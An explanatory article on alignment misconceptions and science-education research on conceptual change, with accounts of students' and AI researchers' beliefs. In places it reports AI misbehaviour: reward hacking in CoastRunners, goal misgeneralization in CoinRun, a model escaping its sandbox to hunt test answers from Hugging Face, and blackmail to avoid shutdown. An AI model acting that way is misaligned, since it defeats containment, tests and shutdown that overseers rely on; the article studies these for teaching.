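# Common misconceptions about AI alignment and the teaching methods that correct them

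## Alignment concepts, and what counts as a misconception

AI alignment is the extent to which an artificial intelligence system pursues what its designers or users intend, and the term also refers to the research field that works on this problem. Common misconceptions among newcomers are that the training process has purposes, that a program without desires cannot pursue a goal, and that a more capable system will be aligned. Physics and biology teachers have dealt with similarly stubborn misconceptions for decades, and education researchers have run many trials of ways to correct them. Very few of those trials concerned alignment, so most advice on teaching it is inferred from research on other subjects.

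### How training works

A current AI model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. Programmers choose the function's general form and leave the numbers to a training algorithm, which repeats the same steps a very large number of times:

1. The model receives an input and produces an output. A language model predicts the next word of a text; a game-playing model picks a move.
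2. The algorithm computes a score for that output.
3. The algorithm works out which small change to each parameter would make better-scoring outputs more likely, and makes the change.

Suppose a language model receives the words "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.20. A common score for such a prediction is the loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A lower loss is better. If the next word is "Paris", the loss is 1.61. A small adjustment to the model might raise the probability to 0.21, which lowers the loss to 1.56, and the algorithm then moves on to the next piece of text. The loss depends only on the output, so two models that produce the same outputs through quite different internal processes get the same score. Much alignment research starts from that fact.

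CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, describes two stages in making a model. The model first learns to imitate patterns in enormous datasets of human language and behaviour. Developers then use feedback and reward signals to push it toward outputs that seem more helpful. Reward is the number a training algorithm uses to adjust the policy, which is the trained rule that maps what a system observes to what it does.

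The score is rarely what anyone actually wants. Rogero (2026) points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing automatic checks for working code. A measurable stand-in like this is called a proxy, and a model can do well on the proxy but badly on the real aim.

### Capability, and two ways for alignment to fail

Capability is how well a system can achieve whatever goal someone gives it, good or bad. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on alignment, separates capability from alignment by looking at failures. A program that gets house prices disastrously wrong is still trying to estimate them accurately, so it fails because it lacks capability. A medical classifier that responds to rulers in its images instead of signs of disease is misaligned, though it may detect rulers very well.

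BlueDot Impact concedes that the line is harder to draw in practice. A language model may give a bad answer because it lacks the ability to give a good one, or because it has the ability but produces something else. Rewording the request often gets a better answer from the same model, so one bad answer is weak evidence for either explanation.

Alignment can fail at two points, which BlueDot Impact illustrates with an owner who wants a company to be valuable (X). An algorithm cannot train on "valuable", so the owner picks a proxy, a rising share price (X′). Training then produces a system whose behaviour fits some third goal (X″), perhaps the appearance of news articles about a rising share price. Outer alignment is how well the training objective (X′) matches what people want (X), while inner alignment is how well the trained model's own objective (X″) matches the training objective. If the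 system hacks the stock exchange, outer alignment has failed because the price goes up but the company is worth no more than before. Hiring journalists to report a rise that never happened would be a failure of inner alignment.

CeSIA's *Misalignment Risks*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, recounts a well-known outer failure from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Developers rewarded an AI player for its game score. It drove in small circles, picked up bonuses, crashed into other boats and outscored every human without ever racing properly.

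Inner failures are stranger, because the reward can be exactly right. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the paper behind the inner and outer terminology, explain how with a toy maze. During training, every door in every maze happens to be red. Compare two objectives:

- **The reward:** 1 if the agent reaches a door, 0 otherwise.
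- **An objective that nobody chose:** 1 if the agent reaches something red, 0 otherwise.

In the training mazes, an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn identical scores, so the scores would not lead the algorithm to turn either into the other. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the first agent goes to a door, while the second goes just as skilfully to a red object.

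Researchers have since observed this. In the CoinRun experiment, which CeSIA also recounts, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent kept running right and ignored coins in plain view. This is called goal misgeneralization, where a model keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

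### The paperclip maximizer

The field's most famous story is about an immensely capable AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Without malice, it converts the Earth, and then growing regions of space, into paperclips and the means of making them, and it resists any attempt to change its goal because that would mean fewer paperclips. People read the story in two ways. In the first, someone gave the AI a bad instruction, and it carried it out to the letter. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published a version close to this, in which well-meaning programmers "make a big mistake in designing its goal system". In the second, nobody asked for paperclips. The developers were training the AI for something sensible, and training accidentally produced a goal that looks arbitrary to humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk,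 has said he originally intended this second lesson, according to the historical note in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki page on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment discussion takes place. The bad instruction is an outer failure and the accidental goal is an inner one, which better wording would not prevent, though it might prevent the outer failure.

### Not knowing, misunderstanding and disagreeing

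Three people are asked what the maze agent will do once the doors are blue. Ana has never heard of training and doesn't know. Ben says it will go to the blue door because the reward was for reaching doors. Carla says training left both possibilities open, but she would also bet on the door, since doors differ from other objects in shape as well as colour and the network may have learned to respond to shape.

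Ben and Carla give the same answer, but only Ben has a misconception. He thinks that a correct reward determines what the agent will pursue. Carla has a hunch about an open question, and an equally well-informed person could disagree with her.

The three need different things from a teacher. Ana needs information. Ben has to give up a belief, which takes conceptual change, meaning learning that revises or replaces an existing idea rather than only adding facts. Carla would benefit from an experiment or someone to argue the other side. A test that records only answers would mark Ben and Carla alike, and Ana too if she guessed well. Counting right and wrong answers therefore gives weak evidence about misconceptions unless the test also records people's reasons.

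### Three classes of candidate

A misconception is a belief that misstates what a term means or how a process works, or an inference that does not follow. Many statements that teachers and researchers want to correct are neither, so it helps to first check which ones are misconceptions.

Some misconceptions are **errors about what a term means or what an algorithm does**. Hubinger and colleagues coined "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself searches for actions that score well on an internal objective. They thought readers were likely to imagine a smaller agent inside the network, so they included a warning in their paper that the term means the network itself. Anyone can check this belief against the paper's definition.

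Some misconceptions are inferences that do not follow. CeSIA describes a common intuition that developers need only specify the right objective. But even if the objective is right, the system may learn to pursue something else. One counterexample is enough to show that the inference is invalid, and CoinRun is one. The conclusion can still be true in a particular case. Ben's agent may find the blue door, but he is wrong to think that the reward guarantees it.

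A LessWrong post, *the flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, blames the usual telling of the paperclip story for a misconception, because it makes the AI sound like an evil genie who would have behaved if the wish had been more precise. That is a fair complaint about what listeners conclude, but it is not a reason to call the telling itself an error, given that Bostrom published a similar one in 2003. The story can correctly be told as one about a badly designed goal. The mistake is to conclude from it that a precise enough instruction would make a powerful AI safe.

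**Claims on which informed people differ.** Claims that informed people still dispute are open disagreements, not misconceptions, however sure a teacher is of the outcome. One example is "Today's chatbots have no goals of their own." *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint statement by an international group of AI researchers, states that scientists still largely lack an understanding of what coherent goals or values, if any, the most advanced systems have. A teacher who marks the remark wrong is therefore claiming knowledge that the field does not have.

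### Sorting beliefs when the terms are in dispute

Deciding what counts as a misconception about alignment is harder because the field doesn't agree on what the term means. BlueDot Impact lists ten definitions from researchers and companies, and some of them differ in substance. For the researcher Paul Christiano, a system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. IBM's definition asks for models that are "as helpful, safe, and reliable as possible". A system that tries to do what a person wants but fails can meet Christiano's definition, though it probably wouldn't meet IBM's.

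Beginners' materials disagree in the same way. CSIS gives an everyday example of misalignment in which a model misses the context and advises someone to walk to a car wash instead of driving. This looks like a failure of competence under BlueDot Impact's distinction, since the model was presumably aimed at giving useful advice. A student who learned the term from CSIS and then took a test written by BlueDot could be marked wrong without holding any misconception.

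The trouble goes deeper than loose wording. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals that share the name:

- **Task Reliability:** a system is misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short of the most competent outputs possible.
- **Social Judiciousness:** a system is misaligned if, where people use it, it creates or worsens undesirable trends in society. A recommender system that maximises clicks exactly as its designers wished can fail this test.
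- **Takeover Avoidance:** a system is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world.

The belief that greater capability brings better alignment is very nearly true by definition under Task Reliability, but it can be dangerously false under Takeover Avoidance. Jha and colleagues give the example of work to reduce a language model's false statements. Someone who cares about reliable performance will call this progress. Someone worried about takeover may object unless the work comes with specific countermeasures, because a better-informed system with bad aims is also better at working around its overseers. The two could disagree about whether the work "improves alignment" without either making a factual error.

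Public and technical usage also differ. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) contrasts the moral harmony that "alignment" evokes in popular and policy debate with the narrow proxies, such as models of human preferences, that engineers work with. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) finds a similar split in "misalignment", which can mean a departure from a specified target or a harmful outcome, and recommends specifying the target in advance rather than reconstructing it afterwards from the consequences. Under the intention-based definition, an AI that competently carries out a fraudster's plan is aligned with the fraudster. Many people find that absurd at first, but they are objecting to the choice of word and may understand how the system works perfectly well.

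Even the definition of "optimization" is unsettled. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Evan Hubinger called it "notoriously difficult to define". His own definition requires an internal search through possible plans or actions. BlueDot Impact infers a system's goal from its behaviour, based on how it might choose between actions. The claim that "the CoinRun agent had the goal of going right" is therefore true in BlueDot Impact's sense, but checking it in Hubinger's sense requires knowing what the network computes internally.

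We can still identify misconceptions about alignment, but we have to define the term first. If alignment means pursuing what designers or users intend, and capability means skill at achieving any goal, then it doesn't follow that a more capable system is more aligned. But someone who uses "aligned" to mean "performs the task well" isn't making that inference, so a teacher should ask which meaning a student has in mind before correcting them.

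### Reading a teaching trial

A trial of a teaching method compares students who got the method with students who did not. Much depends on what the comparison group did instead, because it is harder to outscore students who spent the same time on a good ordinary textbook than students who read nothing. Researchers often report the result as an effect size, g, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). If one group averages 70 points and the other 65, with a standard deviation of 10, then g is 0.5, and if the scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the better group outscores about 69% of the other group. A test given a month later is worth more than one given the same afternoon, because it can show whether the old idea has returned. A test of transfer, which means using an idea correctly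 in a case the lesson did not cover, is stricter still. For example, a student who has studied the red doors example might be asked about BlueDot Impact's hypothetical self-driving car, which learned never to pass a red light and stays put even when a truck with failed brakes is about to hit it from behind.

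## Why some misconceptions survive teaching

Ben could read an accurate explanation of training and still think that a correct reward determines what the maze agent will pursue. Science teachers know this problem well. *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes* (Chi, 2005) reports that more than 3,000 studies had documented naive ideas about science by 1993, and that even lessons that showed students their own answers failing had mostly not helped. Researchers explain this in several ways, which lead to different advice for teachers.

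### Four conditions for giving up an idea

One account holds that students change their minds for much the same reasons as scientists do. Posner, Strike and colleagues (1982), in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*, took this idea from philosophers of science such as Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos. On their view, scientists give up a central assumption when it keeps producing problems it can't solve and a rival looks more promising. Most learning never gets that far. A student fits the new fact into ideas she already has, which Posner and colleagues call assimilation. Sometimes she has to replace or reorganise a central idea instead, which they call accommodation, and they think this is unlikely unless four conditions hold:

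1. **Dissatisfaction.** She has met puzzles that her old idea doesn't solve, and has lost faith that it ever will.
2. **Intelligibility.** She can form a coherent picture of the new idea, which takes more than knowing what the words mean.
3. **Plausibility.** The new idea looks able to solve the puzzles, and it fits the rest of what she believes. Before the twentieth century, physicists resisted what geologists told them about the age of the Earth, because they knew of no way for the Sun to have shone that long.
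4. **Fruitfulness.** The new idea leads somewhere, to further insights or new questions.

Posner and colleagues doubted that showing students a result their idea can't explain would often make them dissatisfied with the idea. The student has to understand why the result is a problem, feel that she must reconcile it with what she believes, care about being consistent, and see her attempts to explain it away fail. If any of these is missing, she can reject the observation, call it irrelevant, decide that science has nothing to do with the real world, or reinterpret the result to fit her idea, all of which are easier than changing her mind.

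Their interviews contain good examples of bending. They asked students who had finished a unit on special relativity, and several physics instructors, to think aloud about two problems involving clocks. In Einstein's theory, the time between two events depends on how the observer is moving. One student was sure that time passes at the same rate everywhere. When she saw that two clocks disagree in the theory, she compared time to potential energy, whose value depends on where one sets the zero. This let her treat the disagreement as a matter of convention and keep her belief in absolute time. A tutor on the same course accepted that a moving rod gets shorter but thought the shortening was an illusion. Both could probably have passed an exam on the formulas.

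The interviews illustrate the theory but don't test it, because nobody counted how many students met each condition or compared those who did with those who didn't. The theory also leaves out a lot by treating learning as a rational activity. *Bridging Reading Comprehension and Conceptual Change in Science Education* (Sinatra and Broughton, 2011) reviews later work in which emotion and identity affect whether students accept an idea, with examples including evolution, climate change and Pluto's demotion to dwarf planet.

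Accommodation is a radical change, but in their 1982 paper Posner and colleagues expected it to be slow, with many false starts and reversals. A student who seems to have changed her mind by the end of a lesson may have accepted one part of the new idea without working out how it affects her other ideas.

### Direct and emergent processes

The four conditions apply to any idea, so they don't explain why some wrong ideas disappear after two hours with a textbook while others last for years. The psychologist Michelene Chi started from a similar comparison. In a study she ran with colleagues, 24 eighth-grade students read 101 sentences about blood circulation from a biology textbook. Beforehand, half thought that blood travels in a single loop, from the heart to the body and back. Afterwards, only one student still thought so, and 71% understood that blood travels in two loops, one through the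 lungs and one through the rest of the body.

Students learned diffusion much less well. When other researchers taught it to 100 tenth-graders using an earlier edition of the same textbook, about three came away with a sound understanding. A similar study found one such student among 252 eighth-graders. The studies used different settings and measures of understanding, so the size of the gap means little, but it is still very large, and some of the students who did worse on diffusion were two years older.

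Chi's explanation is based on ontological categories, the basic kinds to which people assign things, such as objects, events and processes. "A dog is purple" is false, but "a dog is an hour long" is nonsense, because only events have durations. A student who has put a subject in the right category can correct her mistakes one fact at a time. The single-loop students mostly needed to learn that blood picks up oxygen in the lungs, not in the heart. But a student who has put a subject in the wrong category will interpret each new fact in terms of that category, so correct information won't correct her mistake.

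Chi argues that students misunderstand diffusion because they mistake an emergent process for a direct one. In a direct process, particular parts do particular jobs that produce the overall result. In an emergent process, the result is the net effect of many similar interactions happening at once, and no part directs the others.

Suppose a tube joins two beakers of water, and the left one contains 100 molecules of blue dye. Each second, one in ten of the dye molecules in each beaker crosses to the other at random. In the first second, 10 go right and none come back, because the right beaker has no dye yet. In the next second, 9 go right and 1 goes left. The right beaker gradually turns blue until there are 50 molecules on each side. After that, 5 cross in each direction every second and the colour stays the same. The dye appears to flow toward the clear water, even though each molecule is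 as likely to cross from right to left as from left to right.

Chi lists ten features that tend to distinguish the two kinds of process:

| | Direct: blood circulation | Emergent: diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of the parts | Valves open and close, chambers contract | All molecules move and collide |
| Possible interactions | Each part interacts only with certain others | Any molecule can hit any other |
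| Timing | One chamber contracts, then the next | Collisions happen everywhere at once |
| Dependence | The second chamber has to wait for the first | A collision here doesn't depend on one over there |
| Ending | If the blood stops, the parts have stopped | Molecules keep moving after the colour is even |
| Source of the pattern | Groups of parts with their own roles | All the molecules together |
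| Effect of one part | A hole in the heart's inner wall impairs oxygen delivery | The flow continues if some molecules are removed |
| Direction | Valves open the way the blood flows | Some molecules move against the flow |
| Importance | A ventricle matters more than a valve | No collision matters more than another |
| Purpose | The parts serve to deliver oxygen | No molecule moves in order to spread the dye |

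When asked why carbon dioxide leaves the blood in the lungs, one eighth-grader said "it wants to get out into a lower concentration". Chi finds five features of a direct process in this student's answers: the oxygen comes in before the carbon dioxide goes out, the two gases are separate groups with separate jobs, each gas heads in its own direction, all of each gas changes places, and the gas is trying to get somewhere. Textbooks can encourage this view by telling students that molecules move from higher to lower concentration, which is true of the overall flow but not of many individual molecules.

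A student who says "and then" or "wants" may only be using a figure of speech. Chi considers this objection and replies that it is no harder to say that two things happen at once than that one follows the other. That answers the objection for "and then", but it is less convincing for "wants", because people say that printers and old cars "want" things without believing they have desires.

Chi openly acknowledged that the theory was speculative. In 2005 she and her colleagues had no systematic evidence that students read emergent processes as direct ones. They did have evidence for an earlier version of the theory, which said that students mistake processes for substances, for instance by thinking of heat as a stuff that objects contain. But that version couldn't explain misconceptions about diffusion, since students already know that diffusion is a process. By then, the category that students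 supposedly lack had gone through half a dozen names. Its ten features came partly from an analysis of diffusion and students' mistakes about it, so it isn't surprising that they fit those mistakes. A better test of the theory is whether teaching the general category helps students understand emergent processes that the lesson never mentioned, and Chi and colleagues later built training around that idea.

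### Coherent theories or small intuitions

Stella Vosniadou, who studies how children understand the physical world, thinks that a child's wrong ideas are often coherent enough to count as a theory. Young children who hear that the Earth is round sometimes conclude that it is round like a pancake. They have fitted the teacher's word into a picture in which the ground is flat and unsupported things fall, and they can keep using that picture to explain and predict. Vosniadou calls this hybrid a synthetic model, and the underlying picture a framework theory. Sinatra and Broughton point out that the shape of the Earth is hard to teach partly because so much else depends on it, including gravity, the seasons, and day and night.

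Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, sees much less structure. He thinks people have many small intuitions drawn from everyday experience, which he calls phenomenological primitives, or p-prims. One is that keeping something moving takes continued effort, as it does with a shopping trolley. A student who says a thrown ball must have a force pushing it along may be drawing on that intuition rather than a theory of motion, and a different question might have brought another intuition to mind. Researchers call this view "knowledge in pieces".

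The two accounts seem to make opposite predictions. Someone with a theory should be wrong in the same way across many questions, while someone with a collection of intuitions should change her answer when the setting changes. Students do change their answers: *Family Conversations About Heat and Temperature* (Luce and Callanan, 2020) describes research in which a student said that wood and metal objects would reach the same temperature in the hot trunk of a car, but not in a hot oven. Other students thought metal was a good insulator because people wrap soda cans in foil to keep them cold.

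Luce and Callanan explain that each side has its own interpretation of such results, even though they seem to favor diSessa. Proponents of coherent theories say that an inconsistent child is partway between two theories. Chi says that students draw on different features of direct processes at different times, so answers that look fragmented can have a common source. Ten features allow 1,023 possible combinations, and a theory that allows for all of them is hard to refute with any particular set of wrong answers.

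Sinatra and Broughton suggest that both sides may be right about different things, with p-prims as the small pieces and theories as larger structures, and that people probably have coherent knowledge of some topics and fragments about others. This is sensible, but it doesn't help a teacher much unless someone can say in advance which topics are which, because the two cases call for different teaching. If students have a coherent wrong theory, a teacher has to get them to see it as a whole and replace its foundations. If they have a stock of intuitions, most of those are useful somewhere, and the teacher has to show students where each one applies.

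### The objection that experts switch categories too

Based on the category theory, Chi and her collaborator James Slotta advised teachers to avoid any language or analogy that might support the wrong category, such as comparing an electric current to flowing water. They feared that a student who pictures water would keep treating current as a liquid.

Gupta, Hammer and Redish (2008), in *The Case for Dynamic Models of Learners' Ontologies in Physics*, think this is bad advice. Slotta and Chi had inferred students' categories from their words. For example, they took a student who said that a bulb "uses up" current to be treating current as a substance. Gupta and colleagues applied the same method to everyday speech, classroom discussions and physicists' publications, and found that experts also switch between describing things as substances and as processes, often to good effect. If substance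 words were evidence of a misconception, professional physicists would have it too. They conclude that categories are flexible and depend on context, and that a student who isn't allowed to think of current as a fluid loses a useful tool that experts have.

Some evidence counts against their view. Slotta, Chi and a colleague gave heat problems to ninth-graders and to physics graduate students and postdocs. One problem was about hot coffee left for 20 minutes in a foam cup and a ceramic mug. The ninth-graders mostly described heat as a substance that gets trapped or moves from place to place, while the physicists more often described a process of energy transfer. So experts do rely more on the process view when solving problems, even though, as Luce and Callanan note, physics textbooks still describe heat as being "absorbed by the system".

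Slotta and Chi later accepted that the two categories can exist side by side, with students learning which one suits which situation. This was a substantial concession, and the remaining dispute is mostly about whether beginners can handle a useful but misleading picture before they have the better one. Examples of experts switching can't settle this, because experts already know when to stop using the misleading picture. A trial would have to compare beginners who were taught the misleading picture with beginners who weren't.

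### Old ideas under time pressure

None of this explains what happens to the old idea when teaching succeeds. If students replace it, it should no longer interfere with the new one. Psychologists have tested this by putting people under time pressure.

Kelemen and Rosset (2009) asked undergraduates to judge whether statements were good explanations. Some of the statements were teleological, explaining something by a purpose that science doesn't support. A typical example is that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. One group saw each statement for 3.2 seconds, another for 5 seconds, and a third had no time limit. The hurried students accepted significantly more of the unwarranted explanations but made no more mistakes on the control statements, and a second experiment extended the result. The time limits were loose, because students ticked their answers on paper and could still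 do so after a statement had left the screen.

Undergraduates may not know much science. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) therefore gave a similar task to physical scientists, who explicitly reject such explanations of nature. Some had 3.2 seconds per statement and others had as long as they liked. Time pressure shifted answers to the teleological statements by 14 percentage points, but answers to the control statements by only 3. Overall, the scientists accepted fewer of the bad explanations than undergraduates did, but they did no better than humanities scholars. This suggests that long education helps and that scientific training in particular adds little.

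This type of experiment has two problems. First, people in the hurried group usually have to answer most of the statements in time to be counted, and many don't. In one later version with 138 undergraduates, only 34 of the roughly 83 under time pressure met the criteria, compared with 54 of the roughly 55 who had no limit. People who can answer well in three seconds may differ from people who can't, so the two groups are no longer comparable. Second, people under strain tend to say yes. A rushed scientist might even agree that houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark. False statements like that one are the right comparison, but the studies usually pooled them with true statements, for which yes is the correct answer.

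Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel avoided the second problem by taking a different approach. In *Ghosts of Theories Past* (2011), they had asked what becomes of a naive theory once someone has learned the scientific one. For a study published in 2012, they tested 150 college students on 200 statements about astronomy, evolution, genetics, waves and other subjects, according to Scientific American. Science and intuition agreed on half of the statements and conflicted on the rest. For example, "The moon orbits the Earth" is true and looks true. "The Earth orbits the sun" is also true, but the ground feels still and the sun appears to cross the sky.

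Students were slower and less accurate when science and intuition conflicted. Many who had to answer quickly denied that the Earth orbits the sun, and those who answered correctly took longer than they did to confirm that the moon orbits the Earth. A habit of saying yes can't explain this, since yes was the correct answer. Later experiments found the same pattern in other tasks. When asked which of two balls is more likely to float, adults quickly choose wood over lead if the balls are the same size, but they hesitate if the wooden ball is larger.

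In Occidental College's *science fact or fiction*, Shtulman interprets the results as showing that scientific knowledge masks people's first intuitions rather than replacing them. This fits the results well. Hesitation shows that something is competing with the right answer, but not whether it is a whole theory, a wrong category or a single intuition, so the experiments don't settle which of Vosniadou, Chi and diSessa is right. They are evidence against any version of these accounts in which learning deletes the old idea. Vosniadou herself has spoken about intuitive and scientific understandings coexisting, in one of the talks in *Challenges in Learning Science Concepts*, a set of abstracts from NARST, an association for science education research. It would be odd for people to lose the old ideas completely, since some are still useful, as when someone pictures the sun moving across the sky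 to decide where to put a deckchair.

### A learner told that gradient descent "wants" a low loss

Gradient descent is the usual method for the third step of training, which adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. Suppose a teacher tells a student that gradient descent "wants" a low loss. None of the studies above involved teaching machine learning, so the following predictions are inferences from the theories, and a trial could prove them wrong.

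Two questions would help to reveal what the student took from the remark:

- **The valley.** The loss is 2.0, and every small change to the parameters makes it worse. Far away there are settings with a loss of 0.5, but on the way there the loss rises to 2.3. Does gradient descent get there?
- **The swap.** Halfway through training, a programmer changes the program so that it pushes the loss up. Does gradient descent resist?

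In its plain form, gradient descent stays in the valley because it uses only the effects of tiny changes. (Practical versions add some randomness, which can move the model out.) After the swap, it follows whatever calculation the program now contains. But a person who wanted a low loss and knew what lay beyond the ridge would cross it, and would object to the swap.

On Posner and colleagues' account, the student will probably keep believing that gradient descent wants something, because the belief correctly predicts that the loss will usually go down. The valley could make her dissatisfied with the belief, but only if she knows the method well enough to see why it gets stuck. Even then, she can easily repair the belief by saying that gradient descent wants a low loss but is short-sighted. The tutor did something similar with relativity, but the student's repair is better because it gives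 the right answer about the valley. It still gives the wrong answer about the swap. If she gets both questions right and still says "wants", she is probably speaking figuratively and has no misconception to correct.

Chi's theory is harder to apply, because gradient descent doesn't fit neatly into either column of the table. All the parameters change at once by the same rule, and none controls the others, which sounds emergent. But each parameter's change depends on the current values of the rest, and all the changes come from a single overall score that people chose for a purpose. Chi allows for mixed cases, since she doesn't require a process to have all ten features. If the student nonetheless thinks of training as a process with an agent in charge, she should make several related mistakes. She would look for the part of the program that knows the goal and expect it to plan a route over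 the ridge. She would probably also say that carbon dioxide wants to leave the blood. Explaining the calculus again wouldn't help much, because she would take it as a description of how the agent works.

If Vosniadou is right, the student already has a workable theory of how agents behave and will fit gradient descent into it. She will probably end up with a hybrid like the pancake Earth. She might accept that training adjusts numbers but think that the algorithm wants a low loss and passes this wish on to the model. Her mistakes should then be consistent across questions, and correcting only the one about the valley would leave most of her theory intact.

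diSessa's view implies that the wording matters more. "Wants" brings to mind a person striving for something, who would climb the ridge. If the teacher had said that the model "rolls downhill", the student might have thought of a ball, which stays in the valley. She could give both answers in the same lesson without noticing any conflict. That would be fairly cheap to test, by giving half of a class each wording and comparing their answers.

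If Gupta and colleagues are right, teachers don't need to ban the word "wants". A researcher can say in casual conversation that gradient descent wants a low loss and still work out the update correctly, and students need the same ability to switch. On their view, a class that hears "wants" together with the update rule should do no worse than a class that hears only the rule. Slotta and Chi's original advice implies that the first class would do worse, at least among beginners.

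The timed experiments suggest that some of a misconception will remain even after a successful lesson. A student who answers both questions correctly in an exam may still make a mistake if she has three seconds to respond, and so may her teacher. A test of this would need statements that are clearly wrong to agree with. "Gradient descent changes the parameters in order to lower the loss" is a poor choice, because people designed the method for that purpose and agreeing with it isn't clearly a mistake. "Gradient descent avoids a bad region because it knows what lies ahead" would be better.

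## What students and AI researchers have been found to believe

The student who thinks that gradient descent "wants" a low loss is hypothetical, and theories of conceptual change don't show how many real people share her belief. There is little direct evidence of what people believe about alignment, and most of it comes from one instructor's account of politics students, interviews with AI researchers in 2022, and a later survey of 111 experts. Larger studies of schoolchildren and undergraduates cover AI in general but include very little about alignment.

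### Politics students at a public university

In *How my students think about AI* (2026), an instructor who posts on LessWrong as dvd describes what students at a US public university thought about AI that spring and summer. The university has fairly competitive admission and is in a city in a Democratic-leaning state. The students were taking courses on global politics, and few had ever written code. But they had read and heard lectures about AI, its geopolitics and its risks, and each had nearly finished a project with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software on request.

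Every student submitted written views before class, and those who wanted to speak then joined a discussion. The account also draws on a day-long AI workshop for a student organisation, whose participants had chosen to come. It gives a "synthetic consensus" and almost no counts, so dvd's report that nearly everyone agreed is one observer's impression. The instructor also warns that students had probably picked up some of the course's ways of framing AI.

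The students agreed most clearly that AI can't go rogue because it has no desires. They argued that ChatGPT does nothing until someone types a prompt, and that Claude Code builds what people tell it to build. They reasoned that something without desires can't scheme, mind being shut down, or come to see people as obstacles. They expected that even an AI told to make the world a better place would work for a while, check in, and stop when asked.

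They also rejected the weaker claim that an AI might act *as if* it had goals, and for the same reason. So they disagreed about how such systems will behave, not only about the word "want".

The students liked the paperclip story as a parable but didn't think it could happen. They thought a highly capable system would have the common sense to know that nobody who asks for paperclips wants the iron extracted from their blood. dvd suspects that many of them also believe in objective standards of right and wrong that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover and follow. This is partly a guess, because the instructor never asked whether someone could build such a machine on purpose.

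Much of what students and researchers believe about AI may be true, but some draw the wrong conclusions from it. Whether today's systems have goals of their own is an open question, but even if a system has no desires, it doesn't follow that it can't persistently pursue something harmful. A capable system may also well understand a request, but that doesn't mean it will do what the person meant.

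The students did think AI could cause harm. They expected it to take their jobs, and they worried that someone would put an incompetent system in charge of a nuclear power plant. They saw harm from chatbots as the result of a defective product, and talk of "rogue AI" as a way for companies to escape blame, as if Ford sold cars with faulty brakes and complained about rogue cars. In a later comment, dvd explained that this was a moral point about responsibility. Someone can hold that view and still understand misalignment.

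Two people with relevant experience replied to the post, and they recognised different beliefs from it. One had taught undergraduates about AI at a state school and thought the belief about desires was fairly common there too, though some students had found the arguments for existential risk convincing. This teacher didn't remember many students calling those arguments a science-fiction distraction from real problems. The other, who had graduated in June 2026, had often heard classmates call them that but had never come across the belief about desires. The graduate had mostly sought out computer science students who worried about AI risk, which may explain the difference.

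The students held these beliefs even after readings and lectures on AI risk. But nobody recorded what they thought beforehand, so some may have changed their minds, and a few may have become more sceptical.

### The Hugging Face incident

The summer students also discussed a recent incident that none of them had heard of. In dvd's summary of the version they heard, a model that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a supposedly self-contained system and attacked a third party, Hugging Face, in search of the test answers. It did no serious damage. None of the students saw any meaningful misalignment, because OpenAI had told the model to hack and it did. They were more interested in scenarios in which a model uses blackmail to avoid being shut down.

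This is weak evidence of a misconception, though some readers of the post found it disturbing. The class spent little time on the incident, and the instructor admits that it may not have been explained well, since a "sandbox" is hard to explain to people with no technical background. Whether the model was misaligned depends on what OpenAI meant it to do. A student who thinks the whole instruction was "do some hacking" can apply the definition correctly and conclude that the model was aligned. Her mistake is about the facts of the case, and a teacher can correct it by explaining that the model was supposed to stay inside the sandbox.

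dvd thinks that the students would have reacted differently if the model had been taking a physics exam and had hacked its way to the answer key. That would be an easy experiment, with half a class hearing each version. If the physics version struck students as misaligned and the hacking version didn't, the trouble would lie in how they understood the instruction and not in their idea of what an AI can be.

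### What AI researchers objected to

AI researchers had raised some of the same objections four years earlier. Vael Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed them over Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates did 97 interviews in February and March 2022, 92 of them with researchers picked at random from those who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. The invitation didn't mention risks from advanced AI, to avoid attracting people who already cared about them.

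Gates put two arguments to the researchers. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off. The researchers were split on both, and the sceptics gave a variety of reasons:

- Designers won't write reward functions that cause such problems.
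- People will test the systems and fix them before release.
- Normal progress in AI will solve alignment along the way.
- Humans can physically stop the machine, or supervise it closely enough.
- An AI won't become conscious.
- Humans aren't perfectly aligned with one another either.

The objections about testing and normal progress are forecasts, and a person can get a forecast wrong without misunderstanding anything. The objection about consciousness resembles what the politics students believed, and Gates tried to steer conversations away from it on the grounds that an AI could be dangerous without being conscious. The objection about reward functions is a misconception if it means that a correct reward guarantees a correct goal, but it may mean only that designers will be careful, and the single line it gets in the list is too short to tell which.

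The interviews are also an imperfect record of what researchers believed. Gates often argued back, so some answers were replies in a debate. The interviews took place months before ChatGPT's release, when 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. In a follow-up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. There was no comparison group, and the effect may not have made their beliefs more accurate.

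### A survey of 111 experts

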